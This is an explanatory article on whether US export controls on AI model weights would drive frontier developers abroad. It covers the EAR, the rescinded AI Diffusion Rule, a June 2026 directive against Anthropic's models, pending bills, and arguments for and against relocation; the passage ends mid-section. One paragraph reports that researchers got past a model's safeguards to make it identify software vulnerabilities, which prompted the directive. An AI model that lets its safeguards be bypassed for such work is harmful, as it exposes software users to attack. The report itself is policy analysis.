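# Relocation of AI developers to escape national controls on model weights

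## What weight controls are and what a developer could move

The trained parameters of an advanced AI model, called its weights, are stored as a computer file. Weight controls are measures a government can take if it worries about who holds that file. It can require a licence before the file leaves the country, forbid the developer to publish it, or order the developer to keep certain people from using the model. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, could in principle move abroad to escape these controls, a response usually called regulatory flight. Policymakers and their critics disagree about whether the controls would bind these companies or merely drive them out. There was little evidence to inform the dispute until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco developer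 of Claude.

### Weights and open weights

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

Most frontier developers keep their weights closed. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. Open weights are published for anyone to download. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Firms can also run open-weight models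 on private machines, where no billing record shows the use.

Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, unlike selling hosted access. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own copy but cannot find or delete the others. Punishing the developer may deter others from publishing, but it does not recover the weights. The developer's safeguards also may not be included in the download. Anthropic protects its Fable 5 model partly with classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect requests and block the dangerous ones, and a person running a downloaded copy of a model could leave such classifiers out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at publication and concludes that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

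### Three kinds of control

An export licence is permission to send an item out of the country. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces these rules. Under the EAR, "export" covers sending or taking an item out of the country in any manner, including uploading a file to a server in Frankfurt or carrying it abroad on a drive.

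The EAR also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. At an AI company with many foreign researchers, a licence requirement on weights can therefore apply even when colleagues share them within the same office.

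The EAR generally don't cover technology and software that has been made available to the public with no restriction on passing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough to qualify. A licence requirement that keeps this exclusion binds only developers who don't publish their weights. A company would need a licence to give its weights to one customer in Dubai, but not to post them for anyone in the world to download. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has no reason to relocate to avoid this type of export licence. It would have reason to consider relocating only if the government removed the exclusion or banned publication directly.

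Weight controls could include a ban on publishing weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would require developers of the largest models to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not lawfully deploy their models "in interstate or foreign commerce", which includes open-source release. The cryptography disputes of the 1990s first raised the question of whether the US constitution's protection of free speech allows the government to stop this kind of publication.

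Under an order restricting access, the government names a model and a class of people, and the developer must stop those people from using the model, even if the weights never leave its premises. This is the only one of the three controls that applies to hosted access as such, and it can take effect in an evening.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written a general export licence for weights once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

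The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, which the Biden administration had earlier used in an executive order as a proxy for capability. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export the weights of models above that threshold to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. In most of the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and personnel. Open-weight models were exempt.

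The rule's storage condition depended on where a company had its headquarters, so a developer that moved its headquarters from California to a country outside the allied group would have lost permissions. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the controls also covered reexports and transfers within a country, so a lawful shipment to London would not have lifted the controls on sending the weights elsewhere. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

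The Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the interim final rule that rescinded it, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS formally rescinded it in the interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and otherwise concerns chips and remote access to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Diffusion Rule is a useful guide to how officials would draft a weight licence, but it provides no evidence about how developers would respond to one.

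### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government.

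At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

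Khawam describes the letter as notice that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person. In practice, this licence requirement was an order restricting access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known US use of export powers against a particular frontier model. The law firm also warned Anthropic's business customers that they might be making deemed exports whenever a foreign employee used software that automatically passed requests to the models.

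The legal basis is open to dispute, because a person who uses a hosted model receives text but does not receive the weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, since the provider transmits no commodity, software or technology to the customer. The same reasoning would seem to put a chatbot's answers outside the EAR too, though an answer can contain controlled technology, and the government may have had that in mind.

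Anthropic complied, said publicly that it disagreed, and negotiated. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and access returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government expanded early access to future models. Eighteen days is too short for a company to move anything of consequence, so it is unclear from this case what a developer would do under a lasting order. The case does show that the government can shut down a hosted American model within hours, at least when the developer chooses to comply.

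### Controls in force and proposed in December 2026

The US has no general licence requirement aimed at model weights now that the Diffusion Rule has been rescinded and the June directive lifted, and it does not ban publishing them. The ordinary export restrictions on embargoed destinations and weapons uses remain, and the government still has the powers it used to issue the June directive.

Beyond that, controls are informal. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes Executive Order 14409 as setting up a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. Critics of the administration doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that developers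 now effectively need permission. The senators who wrote to the administration in August complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. Both sources are partisan, but after June a developer would have reason to doubt that it could freely refuse an official request.

Three federal bills would put such powers into statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and the power to block dangerous models.

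- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a full licensing scheme: a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, most other measures only after 18 months.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The original version of July 2026 would have let the government suspend development or deployment in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Representative Lori Trahan put out a revised version in November, which adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve their own successors.

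A power to block release amounts to an early order restricting access for a company that sells hosted access, but to a ban on publication for one that meant to open its weights.

California may act sooner. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for the state to have the authority to issue emergency shutdown orders and cap AI self-improvement. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say legislation is very possible early in 2027, because governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

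These are all proposals. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* points out that the federal bills had not become law in late November. The state laws already passed have other requirements: California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined require developers to protect weights against unauthorised access, but this duty leaves the owner free to export or publish them.

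### What a developer could move

Relocation can mean moving any of four things, and a company can move one without the others. It can change its place of incorporation, which is done through legal documents and may not require any employee to move. It can move staff. It can run its training in a foreign data centre while its researchers stay at home and direct the work over the internet. Or it can publish abroad by having a foreign subsidiary or partner put the weights online.

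The table shows what each move might achieve on its own against each kind of control.

| What moves abroad | Export licence | Ban on publication | Order restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | No: the weights still have to leave the country | Only if the ban depends on where a company is incorporated | No, while the model runs on servers at home |
| Staff | No: giving them the weights abroad is an export | Only for people whom the ban does not follow abroad | No: the order can cover users anywhere |
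| Training runs | Yes, unless the rule extends to weights trained abroad | No: the developer still has to publish somewhere | Perhaps, if the model is also hosted abroad |
| Publication | No: a copy has to leave first | Perhaps, if the weights are already abroad and the ban stops at the border | Yes, but only if publication comes before the order |

Reincorporating abroad is the weakest option, and the wording of the proposals weakens it further. The 2025 bill would apply to deployment in interstate or foreign commerce, and the original US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also provides for oversight of development and deployment in such commerce. A developer that reincorporated in Dublin but kept its customers in Ohio would still be deploying in American commerce. Training and publishing abroad is the most promising combination, because no controlled file then starts out in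 the United States. Even that depends on the scope of the controls, and a government that expects developers to leave can write the rule to cover work involving US chips, US citizens or a US parent company.

### The order of events

The entries for publication depend on the fact that sending weights abroad is itself an export. Suppose the United States bans publication at home and requires a licence for export. A developer that has trained a model in Texas and wants to publish it from Singapore must first send the weights there. If BIS refuses the licence, the developer cannot lawfully do this, even if Singapore allows publication. Once a licence requirement is in force, a developer that wants to escape the controls lawfully must therefore train the model abroad, because it cannot move the weights there afterwards without a licence.

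The 2025 rule applied when finished weights left an American data centre, even if their owner was foreign. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that, under guidance published with the rule, American cloud providers were to ask certain customers who trained models on their machines whether they intended to export the weights, and to apply for a licence if one was required.

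When the June directive arrived, Anthropic had already trained the model and had been selling access to it for three days. Sending the weights to a foreign affiliate that evening would have violated the directive.

A developer that takes the threat of controls seriously would therefore have to choose the site of its next training run, and find the chips and power for it, before it knew what the rule would contain or whether Congress would pass one. Alternatively, while no general licence requirement applies, a company can lawfully copy most closed weights to a data centre in an allied country as a precaution. The benefit is uncertain, because a later rule could cover reexport from that country or bind the American parent directly, and a stored copy loses value as newer models overtake it.

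## The case that controls would drive developers abroad

The prospect of rules alone might send a developer abroad if it has to choose where to train before it knows what the rules will be. This worry predates any control on model weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that regulatory flight could make rules for the most capable models "counterproductive". The paper still favoured regulation, including safety standards and possibly licences, and listed flight among the questions it had not settled.

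Opponents of weight controls have since used this worry to argue that controls would drive developers abroad without stopping anyone from getting the weights.

### Who makes the argument

The bluntest version of this argument appeared in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A columnist in CounterPunch, an American political magazine, urged Anthropic and other AI firms to "re-domicile" and move their operations to "places beyond the long reach of Uncle Sam". The columnist recommended governments that would offer "non-interference pledges in return for infrastructure investment and a reasonable tax rate", but did not name any.

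The call to leave came from the columnist, not Anthropic. The column quotes Anthropic's statement only to describe what the government had ordered. In late July the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more regulation of a different kind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he wanted controls on exports of powerful AI chips, an end to industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and safety testing for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

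Industry has made a milder version of this argument. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of it praises open weights for lowering costs, spreading competition and giving customers control. The signatories devote half a sentence to relocation, asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They do not predict that any company would leave, and none threatens to. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limit on open weights, which he thought a reasonable concern after what had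 happened to Fable 5.

Innovation can also shift overseas without any developer relocating. The 25 names on Nvidia's launch copy of the letter (2026) include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two developers founded in Europe. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, European developers could gain users by continuing to publish theirs.

In August 2024 OpenAI wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, saying the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". The company wanted federal rules in place of state ones, and it did not threaten to leave the United States. The letter is weak support for a claim about national controls, because an engineer who moves from San Francisco to Austin is still subject to Commerce Department rules.

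OpenAI (2025) made the other claim in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which complained of "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". The phrase usually describes a company that arranges its affairs to come under more lenient rules. OpenAI meant that China would gain from state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so Chinese developers would benefit without relocating. On weights, OpenAI asked only that controls, "if any", balance the protection of American intellectual property against the spread of American models. It also proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers of countries, with more countries in the top tier, and suggested that companies headquartered in that tier should keep corporate control of data centres there. Under this proposal, as under the rule itself, a developer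 that moved its headquarters outside the top tier could have been worse off.

### The premises

This section presents the strongest form of the argument, as far as possible in the words of people who have made parts of it.

1. Weights are easy to copy. The signatories of the July letter concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control".
2. Talent and money are mobile. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, write of companies that were "highly mobile internationally".
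3. Other states compete for AI firms. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect that some states "may actively promote lower regulatory environments" to attract investment.
4. One lenient host is enough. If the large American firms do not build something, the CounterPunch columnist argues, "it will be done somewhere else and/or by someone else".

It would follow that a country which controls weights on its own loses developers and gains little safety.

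Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei, whose company keeps its weights closed, agrees with the letter's signatories that published weights are easy to copy. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, an early language model. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. But Meta had already given those weights to outsiders, so the leak is poor evidence about weights that stay on a developer's own servers, which are the ones that an export licence of the 2025 kind would cover. Using a free copy also costs money, since running a frontier model usually takes data-centre hardware.

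There is less evidence that talent and money would move. Heim and colleagues note that the large cloud companies already run data centres in many countries and that customers use them remotely, so a developer could send its computing work abroad without moving its offices. They also say that how far businesses would try to avoid oversight still needs study. They discuss oversight of cloud computing, which is a lighter burden than a ban on publication, so a ban would presumably give developers a stronger reason to move.

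Governments may act on the belief that developers would move abroad, whether or not it is true. Britain's Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In office, it did not fully commit to a bill in the first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one possible reason was fear of losing investment, particularly from America. If they are right, the prospect of companies leaving delayed regulation before any had to move.

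Heim and colleagues compare a future haven for AI to Ireland, which used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. They also list India, Japan and the United Kingdom among countries exploring ways to build more computing capacity of their own. In July, Fortune (2026) described China's leader, Xi Jinping, as taking the same "pro-openness, anti-restriction" position that the open letter claimed for American industry. However, a speech supporting openness is not an offer to host an American laboratory, and the Irish comparison understates how hard it would be to become a haven. A country can offer a low tax rate by passing a law, but a host for frontier training also has to supply power and chips. Heim and colleagues note that the United States and its allies dominate the manufacture of advanced chips and could refuse to sell them to states that reject oversight.

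The claim that one host is enough depends on users not caring much where a model comes from. Some evidence for this comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 but about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to try different models, so the share elsewhere could be much lower. The Chinese developers also did not relocate, so their success shows that models cross borders easily but not that developers would move to escape controls.

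Heim and colleagues add two further problems for a government acting alone. Malicious actors and high-risk projects have the most reason to avoid scrutiny, so the work that most needs oversight would tend to move where there is none. As business leaves, the strict country's share of the market also shrinks, along with its ability to oversee what remains. They conclude that governments should coordinate their rules. The signatories of the open letter start from a similar fear but conclude that Washington should hold back. The four premises are compatible with either conclusion.

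### A whole company or a single release

The claim that developers would go abroad can describe large or small moves. In the strong version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic moves its headquarters, staff and training out of the country, which is what the CounterPunch columnist wants. In the weaker version, the company stays, but a subsidiary trains a model overseas, a group of researchers resigns and starts again in another country, founders who would have chosen San Francisco choose Paris, or a foreign partner puts one set of weights online.

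The weaker version does little to undermine controls on hosted models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments could avoid driving developers away by applying their rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based. Users are unlikely to move abroad to use a chatbot, and companies want to sell to them. Scholars have described a "Brussels Effect" and a "California Effect", in which companies follow European or Californian rules well beyond those places because they want access to the market. A company that sells access to its model has to keep serving customers and collecting payment, so a large country can make compliance a condition of doing business there.

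The remedy works much less well for open weights. Someone who gives a model away needs no customers, office or bank account in the country that bans it. The government could punish its own residents for downloading the file, but it would have to pursue many users instead of one developer, and it would have no power over users abroad. A ban on publication therefore works only as long as no developer anywhere publishes such a model.

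As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20 groups could build and publish a model at the restricted level, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year from somewhere the control does not reach. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Halving each group's chance to 2.5% lowers the total only to about 40%. With three groups at 5% each, it is about 14%. The weaker version is therefore most dangerous to a control when many groups can build the model, and few can at the very frontier. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk, because a chip shortage or pressure from the US government could hold back all the groups at once.

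The smaller moves also differ in what they require.

| What goes abroad | What it would need | Effect on a ban on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company | A new home for its staff, chips, investors and customers | Defeats it if the company then publishes |
| A subsidiary | Weights or a training run already abroad, and a rule that does not bind the parent | Defeats it as soon as the subsidiary publishes |
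| Departing researchers | Money and chips for a new training run, since they could not lawfully take the weights | Defeats it after a delay |
| A new firm founded abroad | The same, but with no existing business to give up | Defeats it after a delay |
| One publication | Weights already outside the control's reach, and a willing publisher | Defeats it at once |

The delay in the middle rows could be useful to a government. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. DeepMind developed Gopher, a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. An outside group took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and publish its version openly. A ban that held for a year or two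 could give software companies time to repair the flaws that people could find with a dangerous model, much as security researchers keep a vulnerability secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The delay would be much less useful to a government that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation permanently.

### The facts that would decide it

The strong version needs evidence that leading companies would bear the cost of leaving. The weaker one needs only a capable publisher beyond the control's reach. Between them they turn on these questions:

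- Would the control stop at the border, or follow American citizens, chips and parent companies abroad?
- What would a developer lose by leaving, and how severe would a control have to be before it accepted that loss?
- Is there a country that has enough chips and power, would allow publication, and would go on allowing it under American pressure?
- How many groups outside the control's reach could train a model at the restricted level, and how far behind the leaders would they be?
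- Who would pay for an expensive training run if the developer meant to give the result away and could no longer do business in the United States?
- Would foreign developers publish comparable weights anyway? If so, the control would fail even if every American developer stayed at home.

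## The case that frontier developers could not or would not leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, before the June directive, is the fullest reply to the idea that a leading company would leave. It argues that the president could use powers he already has to stop American developers from leaving, and probably would. It accepts that they may come to badly want to leave because of restrictive federal rules, democratic backsliding, or a government that uses its powers against them. Anthropic had recently faced threats to its defence contracts after a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use.

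Other writers doubt that frontier developers would leave. They think American companies have too much to lose at home, and that talk of leaving is mostly a way of negotiating over regulation.

### What a departing company would have to take

Redwood Research counts a departure as a success only if it frees the company from American leverage. A developer that moved to Toronto but kept renting Microsoft's servers would fail this test, because the US government could still give orders to Microsoft. To be fully independent, the company would have to move abroad with its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the weights.

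The president could block most of a developer's move abroad without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover advanced AI chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company is only moving its own equipment. In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, and a company could hardly set up abroad without such transactions. Redwood Research concedes that these measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own savings.

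A company also could not leave in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and the press would hear of it. A frontier developer would need to move millions of controlled chips out of the country, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Cloud providers, banks and shipping firms would also be breaking the law if they helped, so the company would have to do nearly everything alone.

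The remaining option is to abandon the assets and start again. Redwood Research thinks a company that did this would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead of its rivals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The government could press chipmakers not to supply the company, and any bank that wanted to do business in America would have to refuse it as a customer. The staff would remember a good deal, but probably not enough to compete with companies that still had their weights and code. The argument about hardware is partly inference, because Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing is located and relied on the locations of planned data centres.

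### Whether the government would use its powers

Redwood Research expects that the US government would use its power to block a frontier developer from leaving, even for a friendly country. It compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects an uproar that would push the president to act. It points out that both parties treat the American lead in AI as a security matter, and that the United States has pressured allies before, for instance to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran. It suggests the government might block the move by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services.

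The same government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which counts against this argument. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of the post, the author accepted it as weak evidence that the administration would be more permissive than expected. But the post also gives reasons to treat the cases differently. Nvidia's profits, jobs and taxes stay in America. Officials can defend the sales as a way to keep other countries dependent on American technology, and they can stop the sales later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back.

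The June directive supports part of this prediction, since the Commerce Department needed no new legislation to restrict Anthropic's models. But no company was trying to leave, so the episode is better evidence that officials will act quickly against a leading developer than of how long they would resist one that had decided to go.

The embargo on Anthropic's latest models may also have made other countries keener to receive a relocating developer. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that countries and companies would start looking for alternatives. Two weeks later, Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) described growing ambitions abroad for "AI sovereignty" and frustration with American technology that was also growing.

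### Objections to the argument

Several readers of the Redwood Research post thought it overstated what a company would need to move. One pointed out that frontier developers often rent their computing, so a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. The post's definition of independence already addresses this objection. Such a company would not need to move any chips, but it would gain very little, because an export licence requirement would still cover weights trained in America.

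Another reader objected to the claim that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, since no export restriction seemed to apply to AI weights. This is a better objection, because the United States still has no general licence requirement for weights. The post is right about a company that announces its departure before moving its weights, since the government could quickly impose a requirement. A company that had already stored a copy abroad would be in a stronger position, though it would still need chips to run the model and the government could pursue its executives.

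A reader also objected that, over two years or more, the location of today's hardware matters less than where companies install the next generation. Redwood Research answers that the US government would resist a gradual move too, and that American influence over the chip supply chain would outlast any particular data centre. But the US government has not resisted every data centre abroad, and some writers who want frontier computing in other democracies are counting on that. Grimm, in *Building liberal compute*, says flatly that American AI companies will not move to Europe, and proposes that Europeans persuade them to build there instead. Leicht wrote *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in response to talk among Europeans that Anthropic might emigrate after its treatment by the US government. He dismisses the idea of poaching a whole laboratory "tomorrow", but thinks other democracies could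 offer worried developers a hedge. Both writers would like more AI development outside the United States, which makes their doubts about a full move somewhat more credible.

Readers also disagreed about whether any country could take in a relocating developer. One argued that only the United States, China and the European Union are large enough to host a frontier developer independently, and that every smaller country falls under the influence of one of them. Others suggested Canada, or Saudi Arabia if the financing could be found. One reply was that a host might become more independent once it had a very powerful AI system. But, as the first reader replied, a company that had such a system before leaving America could expect the government to try to seize its servers, and a company that left without one would have nothing to offer its host.

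### Why a company might not want to go

Developers' ties to home may be strong enough to keep them from leaving even if the government doesn't block them. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay by a member of the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI safety laws, notes that technology companies keep their headquarters in Silicon Valley, Seattle and Manhattan, although rents there are among the highest in the country. It argues that companies that won't move a hundred miles to save billions of dollars a year are unlikely to cross the world to avoid rules whose purposes they broadly share. Their scarce experts might also refuse to uproot their families and follow them to China.

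The high rents show that companies value these places a great deal, but they set only a lower limit on that value. We can't infer from them whether a company would stay under a rule that took away half its customers. The writer had lighter rules in mind, such as audits and insurance, and estimated that a strict version would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. A lasting order like the June directive would be a different kind of burden. China is also the least likely destination for most American researchers, and whether they would move is harder to judge if the new office is in London or Zurich.

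A developer can comply with a ban on publishing weights without leaving the country, by selling hosted access instead. Moving abroad would make sense only if open publication were worth more to the company than its American business.

One reader of the essay replied that investment could move abroad even if no company did. SoftBank could invest its billions elsewhere, and Microsoft could build its next data centre in another country. Another reader agreed but thought this was beside the point, since a company could escape American regulation only by giving up its American business, which none seemed likely to do. A weaker version of the first reader's concern remains, since American cloud companies might find it easier to offer DeepSeek's models than to train their own.

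### Threats as bargaining

The same essay quotes Amodei as saying of threats to leave, "That's just theater, that's just negotiating leverage." The essay applies this to leaving the United States, but Amodei may have been talking about companies leaving California, in which case the remark has little bearing on national controls. Redwood Research similarly argues that companies have used the threat of relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation before, and that the threat gives them no leverage if the government can keep them in the country.

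In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri examines what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One premise of this belief is that oversight slows developers down enough to matter. Abiri finds three arguments for that premise in industry submissions and political debate: compliance is expensive, reviews cause delay, and talent and capital will go elsewhere. OpenAI made the third argument during a British government consultation on copyright in April 2025, when it predicted that talent would gather wherever companies develop and train models.

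Companies also bring up relocation when they want government help. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" because of a shortage of electricity, and asked the government to speed up the supply of power.

Abiri says that technology companies "strategically amplify competitive fears" to avoid oversight, but he also says that many policymakers sincerely believe regulation would make them lose the race. He attributes this belief partly to a common tendency to see situations as more competitive than they are. A company's warning can be self-interested and still true, so its motive doesn't settle whether it would relocate.

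Abiri cites evidence that good rules can attract business. In Britain, companies that completed the financial regulator's supervised testing scheme received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and immigration and labour law, with digital regulation a lesser factor. In a survey he presents as data on AI regulation, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the question was about digital assets, so the evidence is weaker than he suggests. More importantly, all of this evidence concerns rules that let a company keep selling its product once it has complied. A flat ban on publishing weights has no conditions that a developer could meet in order to publish. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules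 can do harm.

### Individuals, small firms and single releases

Redwood Research's argument is strongest for a company with millions of chips and thousands of employees. It applies much less to the smaller relocations that could also defeat a ban on open weights.

One reader pointed out to the author that Mistral, a French developer founded and heavily staffed by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, was hiring from American laboratories and buying American chips, and that the US government either didn't mind or approved. The author agreed that staff can probably move abroad, including to foreign competitors, but said they could not bring the intellectual property, the money or enough chips. A mass exodus would also provoke a reaction that a trickle does not. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that emigrants would struggle to overtake the leaders, but a group that wants to publish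 a restricted model only has to reach the restricted level of capability.

Falling costs make it easier every year to rebuild a model of a given capability. According to figures Abiri cites, matching GPT-3's performance cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. He also stresses that employment contracts and trade secret law can protect particular secrets but don't stop researchers from taking their general skill and judgement to a new employer. Redwood Research is probably right that researchers working from memory alone won't rebuild the latest model in time to compete with it, but they might well rebuild last year's.

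Releasing the weights once would require even less, because most of the obstacles in the post apply only to a business that has to keep operating. Redwood Research expects the authorities to notice stolen or smuggled weights because a highly capable model would appear without the long training run needed to produce it. That could expose a company trying to build a business on the weights, but it would be too late if someone had already posted them.

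### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to four points:

1. Whether firms move when rules tighten, which the record of other industries can help to test.
2. Whether a move changes the law that applies.
3. Whether a developer could find the money, chips and people it needs abroad.
4. Whether the state would allow it, even for a company bound for a friendly country.

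## How often firms move when regulation tightens

Companies that face a stricter rule seldom leave the country. In the industries economists have studied most, they more often withdraw a product, make their next investment elsewhere, or stay and lobby. These responses have different consequences for a government that wants to control model weights, though people often call all of them flight. A developer that withdraws a model from one market still has its weights and staff at home, under home law. If it builds its next training cluster abroad, home law still covers its existing models, but it may produce future weights outside the country. A developer that lobbies successfully gets the rule changed without moving.

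### Factories and pollution rules

The longest record comes from environmental regulation. The pollution-haven hypothesis predicts that strict rules raise the cost of making polluting goods and so push production to places with laxer rules. The rival Porter hypothesis predicts that strict rules lead companies to find savings and inventions that offset some or all of the cost. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the evidence on both and concluded that regulation can adversely affect trade, employment, productivity and plant location in the short run, particularly in polluting and energy-intensive industries, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

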